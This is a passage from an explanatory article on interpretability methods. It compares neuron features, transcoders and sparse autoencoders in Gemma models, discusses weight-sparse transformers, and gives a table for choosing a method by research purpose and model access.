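A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the 1B model but accounted for 57.9 percent of all feature activations. For the 27B model, they made up 37.1 percent of the dictionary and 82.8 percent of activations. Their share of activations was larger because they fire more than ten times as often as other features.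 Neuron features were rare in early layers.

Neuron features were also much more stable across training runs. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dictionaries of different sizes from different random initial weights. With about 32,000 features, roughly 94 percent of neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9 percent of other features. With 1 million features, 91 percent of neuron features and about 1 percent of other features had a match. Neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input.

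This suggests that much of what a transcoder reliably learns is already present in the neurons. The other features may still be meaningful, because a concept spread over several neurons could be real even if each training run divides it differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many interpretable concepts among these features. A neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it is not an exact copy.

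They then compared transcoders with the MLP layer itself, keeping only its most active neurons:

| Test | Neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the layer's output | Worse | Better |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better, after training a linear correction | Worse |
| Probing with few units, eight transcoders | At least as good for every model | No advantage |
| Top example contains the two-word phrase the unit should detect | Close to 0% | 75.6% |
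| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Clear meaning over the whole range of activations | Worse | Better |

Without the linear correction, keeping only the top neurons in Gemma 3 4B badly damaged its predictions, so using neurons still requires some training. Two-word phrases are another case where probes can mislead. Neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 at recognizing 1,500 phrases, but hardly any fired most strongly on the phrase itself. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, 20.1 percent did, perhaps because it has many more neurons.

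The last two rows help reconcile the two sides. Neurons have clear meanings at their strongest activations, as Goodfire's researchers argue, but across their full range of activations they are more polysemantic than learned features, as Goodfire's critics would expect.

### Training a model to have simpler connections

Developers can also train a model to be easier to study. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to follow. OpenAI took this approach in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, and Neuronpedia has a section devoted to the paper.

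Limiting a model's connections makes a neuron's inputs and outputs easier to trace, even if the neuron has several meanings. Bricken and colleagues instead tried training a model in which few neurons are active at once, but its neurons were still polysemantic. The disadvantage of limiting connections is that it explains only the new model, so it can't help someone who needs to audit an existing one.

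### Choosing a method

A published dictionary removes most of the cost of using learned features. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of OLMo 3. It also covers plain MLP neurons. If a model has no dictionary, its neurons can be studied immediately, but describing all of them can be expensive. Transluce spent about $21,000 doing this for an 8-billion-parameter model. It is cheaper to find the neurons that matter for a task first and describe only those.

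| Purpose | Type of model | Where to start | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one answer or behaviour | Text | Neurons ranked by attribution | A forward and a backward pass per prompt | Weights |
| Detect a concept that has labelled examples | Text or speech | A probe | Labelling | Activations |
| Detect or steer towards a concept without labels | Text | Neurons chosen by description and J-lens | Descriptions and an average Jacobian, computed once | Weights |
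| Find very specific patterns, such as one phrase | Text | A transcoder or SAE | Training, unless someone has published one | Activations |
| Find what further training changed | Text | The same neurons in both versions | Running both versions | Both sets of weights |
| Find phones or speaker traits | Speech | Neurons, by counting when they are active | Time-aligned labels, or clusters | Activations |
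| Find sounds that nobody has labelled | Speech | An SAE | Training and listening | Activations |
| Build a model with circuits that are easy to trace | Text | Weight-sparse training | A new training run | Control over training |

None of these methods works on a model available only through an interface that returns text. A researcher would have to study a similar open model and then check whether the two behave alike.

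The evidence behind the advice for speech is much weaker, because the 2026 studies of neurons and transcoders covered language and image models. Neurons in HuBERT and Whisper have no gate, so results about the two poles of gated neurons don't apply to them. The J-lens needs a model that outputs tokens, so it can't be used on HuBERT. In the listening test by Faisal and colleagues, names for SAE features did much better than names for the model's original coordinates, but those coordinates were not MLP neurons. Speech researchers should try both methods on the same recordings, include weak activations in the comparison, and switch off the units that each method finds.
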